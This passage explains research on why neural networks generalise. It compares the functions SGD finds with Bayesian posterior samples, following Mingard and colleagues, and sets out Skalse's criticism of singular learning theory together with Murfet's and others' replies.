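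When the width is large, each entry is a sum of many random products. With suitably scaled weights, the four entries behave almost like independent Gaussian variables, so the three visible ones give almost no information about the fourth. Weights that give the right answer still exist, but they have very little of the prior mass. Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to the product of a column and a row. This helps only if the unknown matrix is also close to that form.

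The effect of network size has no consistent direction across these studies. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, width made little difference to random networks, and greater depth made them perform worse. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider random networks did better in most cases, and depth had mixed effects.

### How often training finds each function

Two methods can have the same average accuracy and still find different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compares the functions themselves. In the paper's main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones.

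1. They trained the network from random starting weights until it labelled all 10,000 training images correctly.
2. They recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated that list of labels as the function.
3. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each function appeared.
4. They drew a million functions from an approximate Bayesian posterior and compared the two sets of frequencies.

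The approximation was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a random network of infinite width. In this experiment, it treated the labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise instead of requiring zero training error.

There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both the sampled posterior and SGD. The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten for the functions compared. The posterior sample and the SGD runs had 913 functions in common, which made up 99.96% of the posterior sample and 97.70% of the SGD runs. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD.

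The correlation also appeared with other training algorithms, image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, and a text network on film reviews. It tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, which fits Pakman and colleagues' finding that random sampling and training become more alike with more data.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement between SGD and the posterior by the enormous differences in prior mass between functions. Training probably also reaches functions with vastly more mass from many more starting points. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less biased towards particular functions, SGD and the posterior agreed much less closely. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior sample but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. The average error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for SGD.

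Training details mattered even with correct labels. With Adam and the usual log-loss, the error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size increased from 32 to 512. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so prior mass cannot explain that difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate why networks generalise at all from how tuning improves them, and offer prior mass as an answer to the first question.

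These results support the weaker form of the hypothesis, at least for wide networks trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples. They are less direct than a random-sampling experiment because they rely on the infinite-width approximation and can only measure functions common enough to appear in a sample. The strong form fits the evidence less well. If training sampled from the posterior, an ensemble of separately trained networks should predict about as well as the posterior average. But in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the posterior average did better than an ensemble of 50 trained networks.

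### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2021 study with Mingard, accepts that training is roughly like sampling from the posterior but denies that singular learning theory explains generalisation. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory's account needs an additional assumption:

1. As data accumulate, the posterior favours regions with a low learning coefficient λ.
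2. A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the function almost unchanged.
3. Whether such regions contain simple functions depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions.
4. The theory's general theorems apply to a huge range of maps, including ones that give complicated functions the lowest λ.
5. The theorems therefore cannot show that low-λ networks will generalise well from limited data.

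Skalse adds that classical learning theory already explains why well-behaved learners generalise when they have unlimited data. The puzzle is how a network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images even though it could also fit random labels.

Skalse illustrates the fourth step with a model that has 15 weights and outputs polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse says that, given the single data point (1, 1), the model will favour a complicated polynomial such as x⁴ because it has a lower λ than simpler ones.

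The example does not seem to work as described. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, just as the earlier model that multiplied two weights had a λ of 1/2 when the correct product was zero. Every polynomial in the class then has λ = 5/2. The logarithmic factor in the scaling law favours the constant function over x⁴, because the constant sets the longest products to zero. The general objection still holds, because the earlier model that blends a simple function with a random lookup table does give the table a lower λ.

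The mathematician Daniel Murfet, replying under the post, separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, given that the Bayesian information criterion would penalise it so heavily. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling, and conditions such as relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet answer this, and Skalse replied that this was the criticism.

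Murfet still considers the theory useful for the second question because it connects generalisation to quantities that people can study. For a network drawn at random from the posterior,

expected loss on new data ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much log-probabilities vary across the posterior. One can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. If λ and ν were both 100 and there were 50,000 examples, the last term would be 0.004 nats. But the formula takes these values as given, and an answer would have to come from the architecture and the data.

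Other defenders replied that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model's loss, and that predicting which solutions the model favours is useful even if those solutions are not simple in any absolute sense. One of them also thought people underestimate the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Someone who had written an introductory series on the theory called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed with both points but maintained that the correlation is a fact about neural networks that does not follow from the general theorems.

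Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions have exponentially more weight settings than complex ones, and that training is close to sampling from the settings that fit the training data. This explanation depends on the experiments with Mingard, so it has the same limits. In the random-sampling experiments with a few dozen examples, training is not close to this kind of sampling.

### Why the prior suits the data

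Bushnaq similarly argued in the 2024 discussion that singular learning theory describes how a prior over weights becomes a prior over functions, but not why the resulting prior is a good starting guess about the world. For example, it does not explain why a Gaussian prior over a transformer's weights should suit human-written text.

Prior mass alone cannot explain generalisation. In the problem with seven yes-or-no inputs, suppose that the true function is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities. After seeing 64 labels, a learner will on average get half of the other 64 right, whatever prior it uses. A prior that favours simple functions does better only if simple functions are more common among the problems the learner is given. Pakman and colleagues similarly criticise volume as a fundamental explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as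 well as the training set. They prefer to treat the volume of good solutions as a consequence of the architecture's bias towards simple functions.

Skalse assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions, roughly as a Solomonoff prior would predict, and says that mathematics cannot prove this assumption.
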